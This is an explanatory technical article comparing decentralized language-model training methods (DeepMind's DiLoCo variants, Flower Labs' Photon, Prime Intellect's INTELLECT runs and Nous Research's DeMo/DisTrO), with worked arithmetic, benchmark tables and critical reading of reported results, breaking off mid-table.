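# Flower Labs and other decentralized AI training efforts: DiLoCo, Prime Intellect and Nous Research

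## What is decentralized training, and who are the four groups?

Decentralized training means training one machine-learning model on computers in different places, which exchange their results over ordinary internet connections. Developers normally train a large language model inside a single data center, on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) connected by very fast cables. Few organizations can afford such a site, and power is a growing obstacle. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts. Four prominent groups are working on alternatives to the single site: Google DeepMind, which published a method called DiLoCo; Flower Labs, a company from the University of Cambridge; and the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research. Models trained over the internet remain small by the standards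 of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest used about 1,000 times less computation than the frontier models of the time.

### Why slow links defeat ordinary training

A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the computer reads a batch of text, measures how far off the model's predictions were, and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each parameter to reduce the error. One GPU would take too long to process enough text, so developers use data parallelism. Every node (one participant in the run, from a single GPU to a whole data center) holds its own copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the models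 are identical when the next step starts.

Averaging the gradients is difficult because a gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and the nodes must exchange it at every step. Most systems use ring all-reduce, in which machines pass pieces of the gradient around a ring until all of them have the complete result. Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* that the speed of ring all-reduce depends on the slowest connection in the ring, so one poor link delays every machine.

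To synchronize a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, a node has to send 14 gigabytes, or 112 gigabits. This takes 112 seconds in one direction over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbps). Over 10,000 training steps, sending alone takes about 13 days if the node synchronizes at every step. If it synchronizes only every 500 steps, it sends 20 times, which takes about 37 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other links. Its data-center speeds come from *Photon* (Sani, Iacob and colleagues, 2024), which gives 100 to 400 Gbps inside a data center and 0.8 to 40 Gbps between regions. The slowest link, 60 megabits per second (Mbps), is Epoch AI's figure for a typical consumer upload.

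| Link | One exchange | 10,000 steps, exchange at every step | 10,000 steps, exchange every 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps | 0.28 seconds | 47 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 100 Gbps | 1.1 seconds | 3.1 hours | 22 seconds |
| 1 Gbps | 112 seconds | 13 days | 37 minutes |
| 60 Mbps | 31 minutes | 216 days | 10 hours |

These figures leave out the return traffic and the computing. Epoch AI calculated a more demanding case, with traffic in both directions and 4 bytes per parameter, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 60 Mbps, each update would take about 8 days, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

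To reduce communication between nodes, developers can have them exchange results less often, compress what they send, or do both. DiLoCo and Flower's federated method rely mainly on less frequent exchanges, while Nous Research's DisTrO relies on compression.

### The shared update rule

Fewer exchanges help only if the nodes do useful work in between. DiLoCo handles this the same way as federated averaging, the standard algorithm of federated learning. At the start of a round, every node receives the same shared model. Each node then takes H inner steps, which are ordinary training steps on its own data, without contacting the others. It subtracts its resulting weights from the weights it received, and the difference is its outer gradient. The system averages the outer gradients of all nodes and passes the average to an outer optimizer, a formula that turns it into an update to the shared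 model. This update is the outer step, and the next round starts from the updated model.

In symbols:

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

θ′ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here θ is the shared model's parameters at the start of the round, k is the number of nodes, and θ₁ to θₖ are the parameters of each node's copy after its H inner steps. Δ is the averaged outer gradient, OuterOpt is the outer optimizer, and θ′ is the shared model's new parameters. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts a fixed multiple of Δ from θ, giving θ′ = θ − ηΔ, where η is the outer learning rate.

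If a model has one parameter with a shared value of 10, and two nodes train it separately and end at 8 and 9, their outer gradients are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. With an outer learning rate of 1, the new value is 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. With an outer learning rate of 0.7, it is 10 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 8.95, a smaller step in the same direction. The original form of federated averaging uses an outer learning rate of 1 but weights each node by how much data it holds. If the node that ended at 8 had three times as much data as the other, the new value would be 8.25.

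DiLoCo adds momentum to the outer step. Momentum carries part of the update from earlier rounds into the current one, so changes that keep the same direction from round to round build up. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) chose an outer learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9.

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, so all the savings in communication come from sending it less often. This hurts the model's performance because a node that works alone for 500 steps gets no updates from the others during that time, whereas in data parallelism every gradient is computed on the current model. The copies of the model drift apart, and their average is a compromise between them. Adding nodes makes this worse. Epoch AI calculated from DeepMind's later measurements that going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training computation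 by 1.5. Ten thousand nodes correspond to about 4.4 eightfold increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6, so a run of that size might need six times the computation of a centralized one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it by training a model this way on 10,000 nodes.

### From phones to data centers

The rule began with mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google wanted to train models on phone users' photos and typed text without collecting either. Their 2016 paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning for this method, in which a server sends the model to the devices, and the devices train it and send back only their updates. Phones upload slowly (the paper assumes 1 megabyte per second or less) but compute quickly relative to the little data each one holds, so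 it made sense to do more computation in order to send fewer messages.

McMahan and colleagues started from the fact that if every device takes one step of gradient descent from the same model, averaging the resulting models is equivalent to averaging the gradients. Devices can also take many steps before their models are averaged, but the equivalence is then lost, and the average of several separately trained neural networks may not be any good. The researchers tested this with two small networks for recognizing handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 examples. The average was bad when the networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of federated averaging begins with a common model. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 100 times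 fewer rounds of communication than synchronized training.

The same arithmetic has also been used inside the data center, where it is called local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the basic training step). Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, treated it purely as a way to save communication. Local SGD ranges from averaging at every step (H = 1), which is ordinary parallel training, to averaging only once, at the end. Stich proved that, compared with averaging at every step, the number of exchanges can be cut by a factor of up to the square root of the total number of steps without slowing convergence by more than a constant factor. The proof covers strongly convex problems, which have a single lowest point. Neural network training is not strongly convex, so how large H can be for a language model has to be found by experiment.

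*Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) showed that a server can treat the average difference between models as a gradient and feed it to more elaborate optimizers. DiLoCo combines these ideas to train language models. Its inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimizer for such models, its outer optimizer is Nesterov momentum, and H is 500 by default. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging as the outer step, but it performed poorly. Their nodes were "islands" of well-connected processors with weak links between them, rather than phones, and their largest model had 400 million parameters.

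### Three meanings of "decentralized"

"Decentralized" can describe where the computers are, where the data are, or who is in charge. A training run can decentralize any one of these without changing the other two.

Spreading training across many locations does little by itself to change who builds AI. Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, but in each case a single company directed all of the sites. DiLoCo suits this arrangement well. In their DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues gave each node a different part of the training text, but the text came from a public dataset that anyone could have stored in one place.

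Federated learning trains a shared model on data held in separate places. For example, several hospitals may want a common model that predicts sepsis, but the law forbids them to pool patient records. With federated learning, each hospital receives the model, trains it on its own records and sends back an update. Control remains central because a server selects the participants, collects their updates and issues the next model. McMahan and colleagues concede that participants must place some trust in this server. Federated learning also does not guarantee privacy by itself. McMahan and colleagues note that an update to a simple model based on word counts can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. Developers can add further protection, such as random noise in the updates.

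Dispersed control is the most demanding of the three. Kryś and colleagues would reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. They call all other multi-site runs "distributed". They also distinguish two kinds of center that a run may still have, which are a single server that handles synchronization and an organization that assigns the work, monitors the machines and manages the resources. A run without the server can still have the organization. When they wrote in July 2025, no training protocol was fully decentralized.

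Most of the four groups' systems keep some form of coordinator. Flower's system for language models has a central aggregator, which one of the participating institutions or a trusted third party can host. Nous Research has gone furthest in decentralizing the coordinator itself. Its paper *Democratizing AI* describes the coordinator of its Psyche network as a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The program keeps the list of participants, moves the training run from one phase to the next and supplies the random numbers that determine who processes which data. No single company's server hosts the program, but the network's roadmap began with a test phase open only to approved participants.

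### The four groups

Google DeepMind is the oldest and by far the largest of the four groups. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, in 2023. It mainly does general AI research and develops the Gemini models, and low-communication training is one of its many research areas.

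Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann founded Prime Intellect. The company published a survey of globally distributed training in April 2024 and opened an exchange for computing power that July. Since then it has trained the INTELLECT series of models, and in 2026 it launched Lab, a platform where customers train their own models.

Nous Research grew out of an online community of volunteers and became a company in 2023. Its founders include Jeffrey Quesnelle and Karan Malhotra. It is best known for Hermes, a family of language models with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters. It also builds the Psyche network. Kryś and colleagues put Nous's funding at $50 million by mid-2025, compared with $20 million each for Prime Intellect and Flower Labs.

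Flower Labs grew out of federated learning, and its founders met at the University of Cambridge. Daniel Beutel was a doctoral student there, Taner Topal a visiting researcher from industry, and Nicholas Lane a professor of machine learning who had also directed Samsung's AI laboratory in the city. Kahn (2024) reports in *AI startup Flower Labs, whose software allows AI models to be trained* that they created the Flower framework as a research project in 2020, maintained it for two years as academic open-source software, and founded the company in March 2023 after large businesses and government agencies had begun using it. Beutel became chief executive, Topal chief operating officer and Lane chief scientific officer.

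The framework is free software that runs the rounds of federated learning. It works with the common machine-learning libraries, so a hospital or bank can adapt an existing project instead of writing a new one. Flower Labs sells custom services and support for it. By September 2026, the company had offices in London and Hamburg, had raised over £23 million, and had started to offer its own language model under licence, according to Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

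Federated learning had worked best with small models, because each participant must normally store and train a complete copy. Language models were therefore an unlikely field for Flower, but in March 2024 the company and Lane's Cambridge laboratory announced one with 1.3 billion parameters, which they had trained from scratch using federated learning. In *Introducing FlowerLLM*, Lane, Sani and Iacob wrote that it was more than three times the size of the largest model DeepMind had trained with DiLoCo.

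## How does Flower's federated method differ from DiLoCo?

Flower's method and DiLoCo use the same basic update rule but make different assumptions about who controls the data and machines. After FlowerLLM, researchers at Flower Labs and Cambridge built Photon, a system that lets separate institutions train one language model together, each using its own text and GPUs. DiLoCo assumes a single operator controls all the data and machines. Separately, DiLoCo adds momentum to the outer step, while Photon takes a plain average and uses more aggressive settings inside each node.

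### One round of Photon

In Photon, a central aggregator holds the shared model and the participating institutions are the nodes. Each round has four stages:

1. The aggregator picks nodes at random from the federation's members and sends them the current model.
2. Each node connects the model to a stream of text from its own storage and checks its hardware. If fast cables link its GPUs, they train together in the ordinary way. If not, they train separate copies, which the node then averages.
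3. After a fixed number of inner steps (500 in the largest runs), the node returns its model. It can first compress the result or add noise to it.
4. The aggregator computes and averages the nodes' outer gradients, then takes the outer step.

Flower's outer step uses a learning rate of 1 and no momentum, so the new model is the average of the models the nodes return. Sani and colleagues assume that each node has an internet connection averaging 2.5 Gbps, which suits a university or a hospital group better than a volunteer with a home computer.

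Photon's nodes may join or leave between rounds. AdamW, the inner optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients. In the billion-parameter runs, Photon's nodes discard these averages after each round because a node may not take part in the next one, while DiLoCo's nodes keep them. Photon also tolerates nodes that fail during a round. In a test with eight nodes and a 125-million-parameter model, training still converged when four nodes dropped out of every round, though it took longer. It failed when seven dropped out.

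### Small batches and high learning rates

A node's learning rate sets how far the parameters move after each batch of text. Small batches give noisy gradients, so developers normally use low learning rates with them. When Sani and colleagues trained a model centrally on small batches without lowering the rate, training always diverged. In Photon, the averaging between rounds removes much of the noise, so each node can combine a high learning rate with a small batch that suits its GPU.

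For the 125-million-parameter model, the centralized recipe used batches of 256 sequences and lowered the learning rate gradually over 5,120 steps. Photon's nodes used batches of 32, an eighth of the size, and lengthened the schedule eightfold, to 40,960 steps. A four-node run took only about 9,000 steps per node, and the learning rate was still about 90% of its peak at that point.

High learning rates also offset the way averaging shrinks the update. The outer gradients of different nodes tend to be almost perpendicular, so their average is much shorter than any one of them. For eight perpendicular outer gradients of equal length, the average is only 1/√8, or about 35%, as long as each one. Photon compensates by taking larger inner steps, while DiLoCo uses a stronger outer step.

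The evidence for Photon's recipe comes from the small model. In the runs with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, each node used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule as the centralized baseline.

### Network layout and privacy

Photon can combine the nodes' models in three ways, and it picks the fastest one that the participants' connections and privacy rules allow. The times below are calculated from Sani and colleagues' formulas for a 14-gigabyte model, four nodes and 10 Gbps links.

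| Layout | Time per exchange | Tolerates dropouts | Nodes contact each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | 45 seconds | Yes | No |
| Every node sends to every other | 34 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Ring | 17 seconds | No | Yes |

If privacy rules forbid direct contact between participants, they have to communicate through a central server. This is the slowest layout, but at the speed of the 7-billion-parameter run, 500 inner steps take more than four hours, so an extra half-minute per round hardly matters. The server becomes a bottleneck when there are many nodes, because it has to receive a full model from each.

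Keeping the raw text local may be enough to comply with a law or contract that forbids sharing records. But the model updates can reveal some of that text. Encrypting them in transit only protects them from eavesdroppers, because the aggregator still reads each one.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the aggregator. Suppose two nodes have updates of 2 and 1 and agree on a secret random number, 5. The first adds it and sends 7, and the second subtracts it and sends −4. The aggregator can add these to get the sum of the updates, 3, but cannot recover either update. Secure aggregation does not stop the combined model from memorizing passages from someone's records. To reduce that risk, nodes can add random noise to their updates, which limits the influence of any single record but usually makes the model less accurate. Photon supports both protections as options.

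### The 7-billion-parameter run

Sani and colleagues trained Photon's largest model, which had 7 billion parameters, at four sites, in Utah, Texas, Quebec and the Indian state of Maharashtra. Each site had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the aggregator was in England. The model reached a perplexity of 13.8, compared with 16.6 for a centrally trained baseline. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

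Sani and colleagues describe the two runs as using the same computing resources. However, each of the four nodes had a batch of 1,024 sequences, as large as the baseline's entire batch, so Photon processed four times as much text per step. The lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that federated training learns better from the same data. The data were also not private, since the researchers split C4, a public collection of web text, at random among the nodes. In smaller experiments they gave nodes different kinds of text, such as academic papers and novels. Training still worked, but it fluctuated more when only some of the nodes took part in each round. Sani and colleagues also cite DEPT, another paper from the Cambridge group, which found that averaging updates from very different datasets can make a model's main layers more robust.

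The time saving has a similar catch. Photon took 95.6 hours to reach the same perplexity that the baseline reached in 147.9. Of this, computing took 95.5 hours for Photon and only 50.7 for the baseline, which spent the other 97.2 hours exchanging gradients. The reported speeds and batch sizes imply that Photon needed about twice as much text to get there. Sani and colleagues calculated the total times from training speeds and an assumed link of 10 Gbps; they did not time two complete runs over such a link. Rescaling their communication times for other links gives:

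| Slowest link | Centralized method | Photon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 1,023 hours | 96.5 hours |
| 10 Gbps (as reported) | 147.9 hours | 95.6 hours |
| 22 Gbps | 94.9 hours | 95.5 hours |
| 100 Gbps | 60.4 hours | 95.5 hours |

Photon is thus much faster over ordinary internet links and slower inside a data center. The model was weak by the standards of its time. It scored 26.3% on MMLU, a four-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

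### DiLoCo's outer optimizer

DiLoCo's outer step uses Nesterov momentum. The system stores a running total v of past outer gradients, which starts at zero, and updates the model as follows:

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

Here Δ is the averaged outer gradient, μ is the momentum (0.9) and η is the outer learning rate (0.7). If a parameter is 10 and Δ is 1.5, the first outer step subtracts 0.7 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5), or about 2.0, leaving about 8.0. Plain averaging would subtract 1.5. If Δ stayed at 1.5 in every round, DiLoCo's step would grow towards 10.5, seven times Δ.

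Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a 150-million-parameter model with eight nodes, starting from a partly trained model. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computation, while communicating 500 times less. Using that computation to run eight times as many ordinary steps in sequence lowered perplexity further, to 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time but uses computation less efficiently, as Photon does.

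### Is Photon twice as fast as DiLoCo?

Sani and colleagues report that Photon converges twice as fast as DiLoCo. Training a 125-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 35 on four nodes took 9,516 seconds with Photon and 19,033 with DiLoCo, and the ratio was similar with two and eight nodes. These times, too, come from the researchers' formulas, and they chose DiLoCo's settings themselves.

Flower's choice of outer learning rate matters most. Its researchers tried 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and found that the higher values sped up training at first but then made it unstable. They therefore used 0.1 instead of the 0.7 that DeepMind recommends. At 0.1, DiLoCo's first outer step is only 0.19 times the averaged outer gradient, and it takes many rounds to build up to the full-sized step that plain averaging takes from the start. The comparison therefore gave DiLoCo a slow start. The paper also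 lists the same inner learning rate and schedule for both methods, an aggressive recipe designed for Photon. DiLoCo might have tolerated a higher outer rate with smaller inner steps.

The two groups also trained under very different conditions. Photon's four-node run processed 2.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 32 sequences per node. DeepMind trained for 88,000 steps in batches of 512 sequences. Sani and colleagues put DeepMind's total at 369 billion tokens, or 46 billion if the eight nodes split each batch. These differences may explain why plain averaging performed poorly for DeepMind but better than momentum for Flower. Flower's result supports plain averaging for a small model trained briefly on small batches. It provides little evidence about larger models, because Sani and colleagues compared their billion-parameter models only with centralized training.

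### The cost of adding nodes

DeepMind and Google later measured how much quality DiLoCo loses as nodes are added. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of increasing size with one to eight nodes. For each model size, they used the same total amount of text regardless of the number of nodes. The nodes synchronized every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) compared with data parallelism.

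| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not reported |

Adding nodes raises loss by less in larger models. The 1.1% increase in loss at 2.4 billion parameters amounts to about 2.5% higher perplexity. With two nodes, the larger models did slightly better than with data parallelism, probably because of the outer momentum. DiLoCo with a single node also beat data parallelism at every size. Compared with single-node DiLoCo, loss with eight nodes was about 1.5% higher at 2.4 billion parameters.

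Charles and colleagues also found that the best outer learning rate does not depend on model size once models are large enough, but rises with the number of nodes and the number of steps between exchanges. An operator can therefore tune it on a small model, using less compute.

### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo sends the whole model at once, so the link is idle for hundreds of steps and then carries everything while the nodes wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes.

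Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them at different times. For example, if there are two fragments and each is exchanged every 100 steps, the first goes out at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak falls. Nodes continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined fragment arrives a few steps later, each node blends it with its own newer version. Streaming DiLoCo also compresses each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, a quarter of the usual 16, with no observed loss of quality.

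In simulations of training models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 Gbps were enough for nodes to spend 95% of their time computing, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps. The actual training runs used two nodes and models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every node wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed this requirement. Its nodes, called learners, train without waiting for one another. A central synchronizer, running on ordinary processors, collects one fragment at a time, combines the versions it has received and sends back the result.

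The synchronizer can proceed once a minimum number of nodes, called a quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments, the quorum was one. If there is time before the next update is due, the synchronizer waits a little longer for other nodes, a delay called the grace window. It then weights each node's contribution by the number of tokens the node has processed since the last update, multiplied by its number of tokens per step. A node therefore gets half the weight of another if it has taken half as many steps with the same batch size, and a quarter if it has taken the same number of steps with half the batch size.

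The researchers needed the grace window when they mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips. Waiting for all eight nodes left chips idle 16% of the time. A quorum of one without a grace window removed the idle time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the window raised the score to 37.0 with no idle time.

Decoupled DiLoCo's main purpose is to survive hardware failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues measured this resilience with goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. They simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism stops whenever a chip fails. "Elastic" data parallelism pauses briefly, then continues without the affected group of chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a failure interrupts only the node that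 contains the failed chip.

| Simulated goodput | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 nodes | 98% | 88% | 80% |

To test whether chip failures harmed the result, the researchers trained models on thousands of chips and removed parts of the batch according to simulated failures. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained with failures simulated at the rate for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. In separate runs without simulated failures, Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

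*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over real connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. According to the paper, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. The result is stronger evidence of practical use than the goodput figures, which depend on the assumed failure rate and recovery time.

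### Separate owners or one operator

With these changes, DiLoCo has moved closer to federated learning. It now has a central server, as Photon does. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compare their quorum to the federated learning practice of inviting more devices than the server needs, because some will fail to reply. But low-communication training does not require a central server. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) had each node exchange models with only one or two randomly chosen others, and their results stayed close to DiLoCo's.

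The lasting difference is what the server may read and what the nodes may share. Decoupled DiLoCo's synchronizer reads each node's parameters separately, along with its step and token counts, and a node that returns after a long failure copies its state from another node. This is not a problem when Google owns every machine and all the text. Among hospitals or banks, it would expose each participant's update to the server's operator, and sometimes to another participant. Photon lets such institutions keep their text on their own machines, avoid connecting directly to one another and hide their individual updates from the aggregator.

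## How do Prime Intellect and Nous Research train over the internet?

Prime Intellect and Nous Research have both trained models on machines owned by many different parties, but they save bandwidth in different ways. Prime Intellect began with DiLoCo, then moved to a kind of reinforcement learning in which most machines don't have to synchronize with one another. Nous Research exchanges updates at every step and compresses them heavily. Neither group trained its latest large model from scratch over the internet.

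### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens over 42 days in October and November 2024. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) lists 30 companies and individuals who supplied the machines, which were in up to eight data centers on three continents. The run started with 4 nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and peaked at 14. Contributors needed Prime Intellect's approval to join.

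The nodes took 100 inner steps between exchanges, not DiLoCo's usual 500, and sent each number of the outer gradient in 8 bits instead of 32. Together these cut traffic by a factor of 400. The cost of distance was still visible:

| Location of the nodes | Computing per round | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 38 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 85.6% |
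| Three continents | 38 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 83.0% |

The links ran at 0.5 to 4 Gbps and sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. The nodes exchanged updates around a ring, so a background program kept measuring the connections and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. When a new node joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Training continued when a single node left, but when 4 of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy.

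INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and LLaMA-7B scored 78.2%. These results show that DiLoCo works at 10 billion parameters on hardware with many owners. They don't measure how much DiLoCo reduced quality, because the models differ in data and design and Prime Intellect did not train the same model centrally for comparison.

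### INTELLECT-2

For its next model Prime Intellect dropped pre-training. It took QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model from Alibaba, and improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. The problems were 259,000 mathematics questions and 26,000 programming tasks, all of which a program can mark. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a loop with five stages:

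1. A contributor's machine downloads recent model weights and asks a server which training step still needs answers.
2. It generates answers to problems that a formula assigns to it, so it cannot pick the easy ones. It also marks them, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. It uploads the answers, and Prime Intellect's validators check that the right model produced them.
4. A cluster that Prime Intellect trusts collects 4,096 accepted answers, 16 to each of 256 problems, and uses them to update the model.
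5. Relay servers send the new weights out to the contributors.

The update depends on how each answer compares with the others to the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average mark is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. If all 16 get the same mark, the model can't learn from the comparison, so the system discards the answers and asks for more. This filtering is one reason the contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer.

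Contributors send text rather than gradients. A batch of 4,096 answers with 10,000 tokens each takes up about 160 megabytes at 4 bytes per token, excluding the accompanying proofs. The weights sent back to contributors are much larger, at 62 gigabytes, and took an average of 14 minutes to reach all nodes. That delay would leave GPUs idle in pre-training, but here contributors keep generating answers with an older model while the trainer works on answers that have already arrived. This method, called asynchronous reinforcement learning, works because a slightly outdated model still produces useful answers. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on answers up to four steps out of date worked as well as training on fresh ones. INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps.

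Generating text also takes less memory than training, so contributors could use consumer GPUs. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes.

### Checking strangers' answers

A contributor who wants credit for less work could run a smaller model or cut its answers short. Prime Intellect's main defence is a system called TOPLOC. As a machine generates an answer, it stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, which slows generation by about 1%. The validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares fingerprints, allowing for small differences between GPUs. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model can read a finished text all at once but must generate it one token at a time. Validators can also check a random sample, because contributors do not know which answers will be in it. If a file fails, its sender receives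 a penalty and loses its place in the run.

Other checks look for answers that stop at an implausible point, or text that a different model seems to have written. The rewards are less well protected. Contributors' machines run the tests on generated code, and the only listed check on the rewards they report is that the values fall within permitted bounds, so a false "correct" would pass.

### What the run gained

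| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are small. The 2.2 points gained on AIME 2024 amount to less than one of its 30 problems. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. They also wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks, so they deducted 0.3 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens by which an answer missed its target length. The model had not learned to meet these targets by the end of the run. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the training loop runs smoothly with outside contributors, but weak evidence that it makes better models.

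### INTELLECT-3 and after

INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, has more than 100 billion parameters. Prime Intellect again used asynchronous reinforcement learning, but ran it in one place, on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. The model's size is a likely reason, since its weights take up at least 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, and broadcasting them at INTELLECT-2's speed would take about 45 minutes.

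Prime Intellect announced no further INTELLECT model on its blog between then and early June 2026. Its posts from those months are mostly research articles and partnership news, including one on post-training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models on Lab, Prime Intellect's platform for customers. Its last large project with volunteers' machines before INTELLECT-3 was SYNTHETIC-2, in mid-2025, which produced four million worked solutions to use as training data but did not train a model.

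### DeMo and DisTrO

Nous Research's method, DisTrO, reduces the size of each message. It builds on an algorithm called DeMo (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compresses momentum, the running total of past gradients, much as JPEG compresses an image. JPEG describes the image as a sum of smooth and rapid waves and leaves out the waves that contribute least.

Each node keeps its own momentum and adds its latest gradient to it. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and converts each block into wave strengths with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). It sends only the few largest of the 4,096 values in each block, along with their positions, and subtracts what it sent from its own momentum. Whatever it did not send stays there for later steps. In symbols, for node i:

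mᵢ ← μmᵢ + gᵢ

qᵢ = Largest(DCT(mᵢ))

mᵢ ← mᵢ − α × InverseDCT(qᵢ)

θ ← θ − η × sign(InverseDCT(q₁ + … + qₖ))

Here mᵢ is the node's momentum, gᵢ its gradient, qᵢ the values it sends, θ the model's parameters, k the number of nodes and η the learning rate. μ, usually 0.999, sets how slowly old gradients fade, and α is the share of the sent values that the node subtracts. The last line moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down.

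For a block with just two numbers, 5 and 3, the transform gives their average, 4, and half their difference, 1, apart from scaling. If the node may send only one value, it sends the 4. The other nodes reconstruct the block as 4 and 4, and with α = 1 the sending node keeps the remainder, 1 and −1. If the next gradients are also 5 and 3, the unsent half-difference grows to about 2, 3 and then 4. At the fifth step it is larger than the average, so the node sends it instead. Small but persistent signals therefore arrive late instead of being lost.

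In Psyche, Nous Research shrinks messages further by sending only each selected value's position and whether it is positive or negative. This makes messages less than a third of the size. Nodes also start the next step while the previous step's results are still arriving.

DiLoCo and DeMo can send similar amounts of data, but on different schedules. For a model of about 1 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism sends 2,417 megabytes per step. DiLoCo would send that much once every 500 steps, an average of 4.8 megabytes per step. DeMo sends 3.4 megabytes per step if it keeps one value per block and 55 if it keeps 16. A DiLoCo node can work alone for half an hour before it has to exchange a huge file. DeMo requires a connection at every step, but these frequent exchanges keep the copies of the model from drifting far apart.

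### Tests of DeMo

Peng and colleagues trained models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using 64 H100 GPUs. The table gives the larger model's accuracy on three tests.

| Method | Sent per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with AdamW | 2,417 MB | 43% | 51% | 68% |
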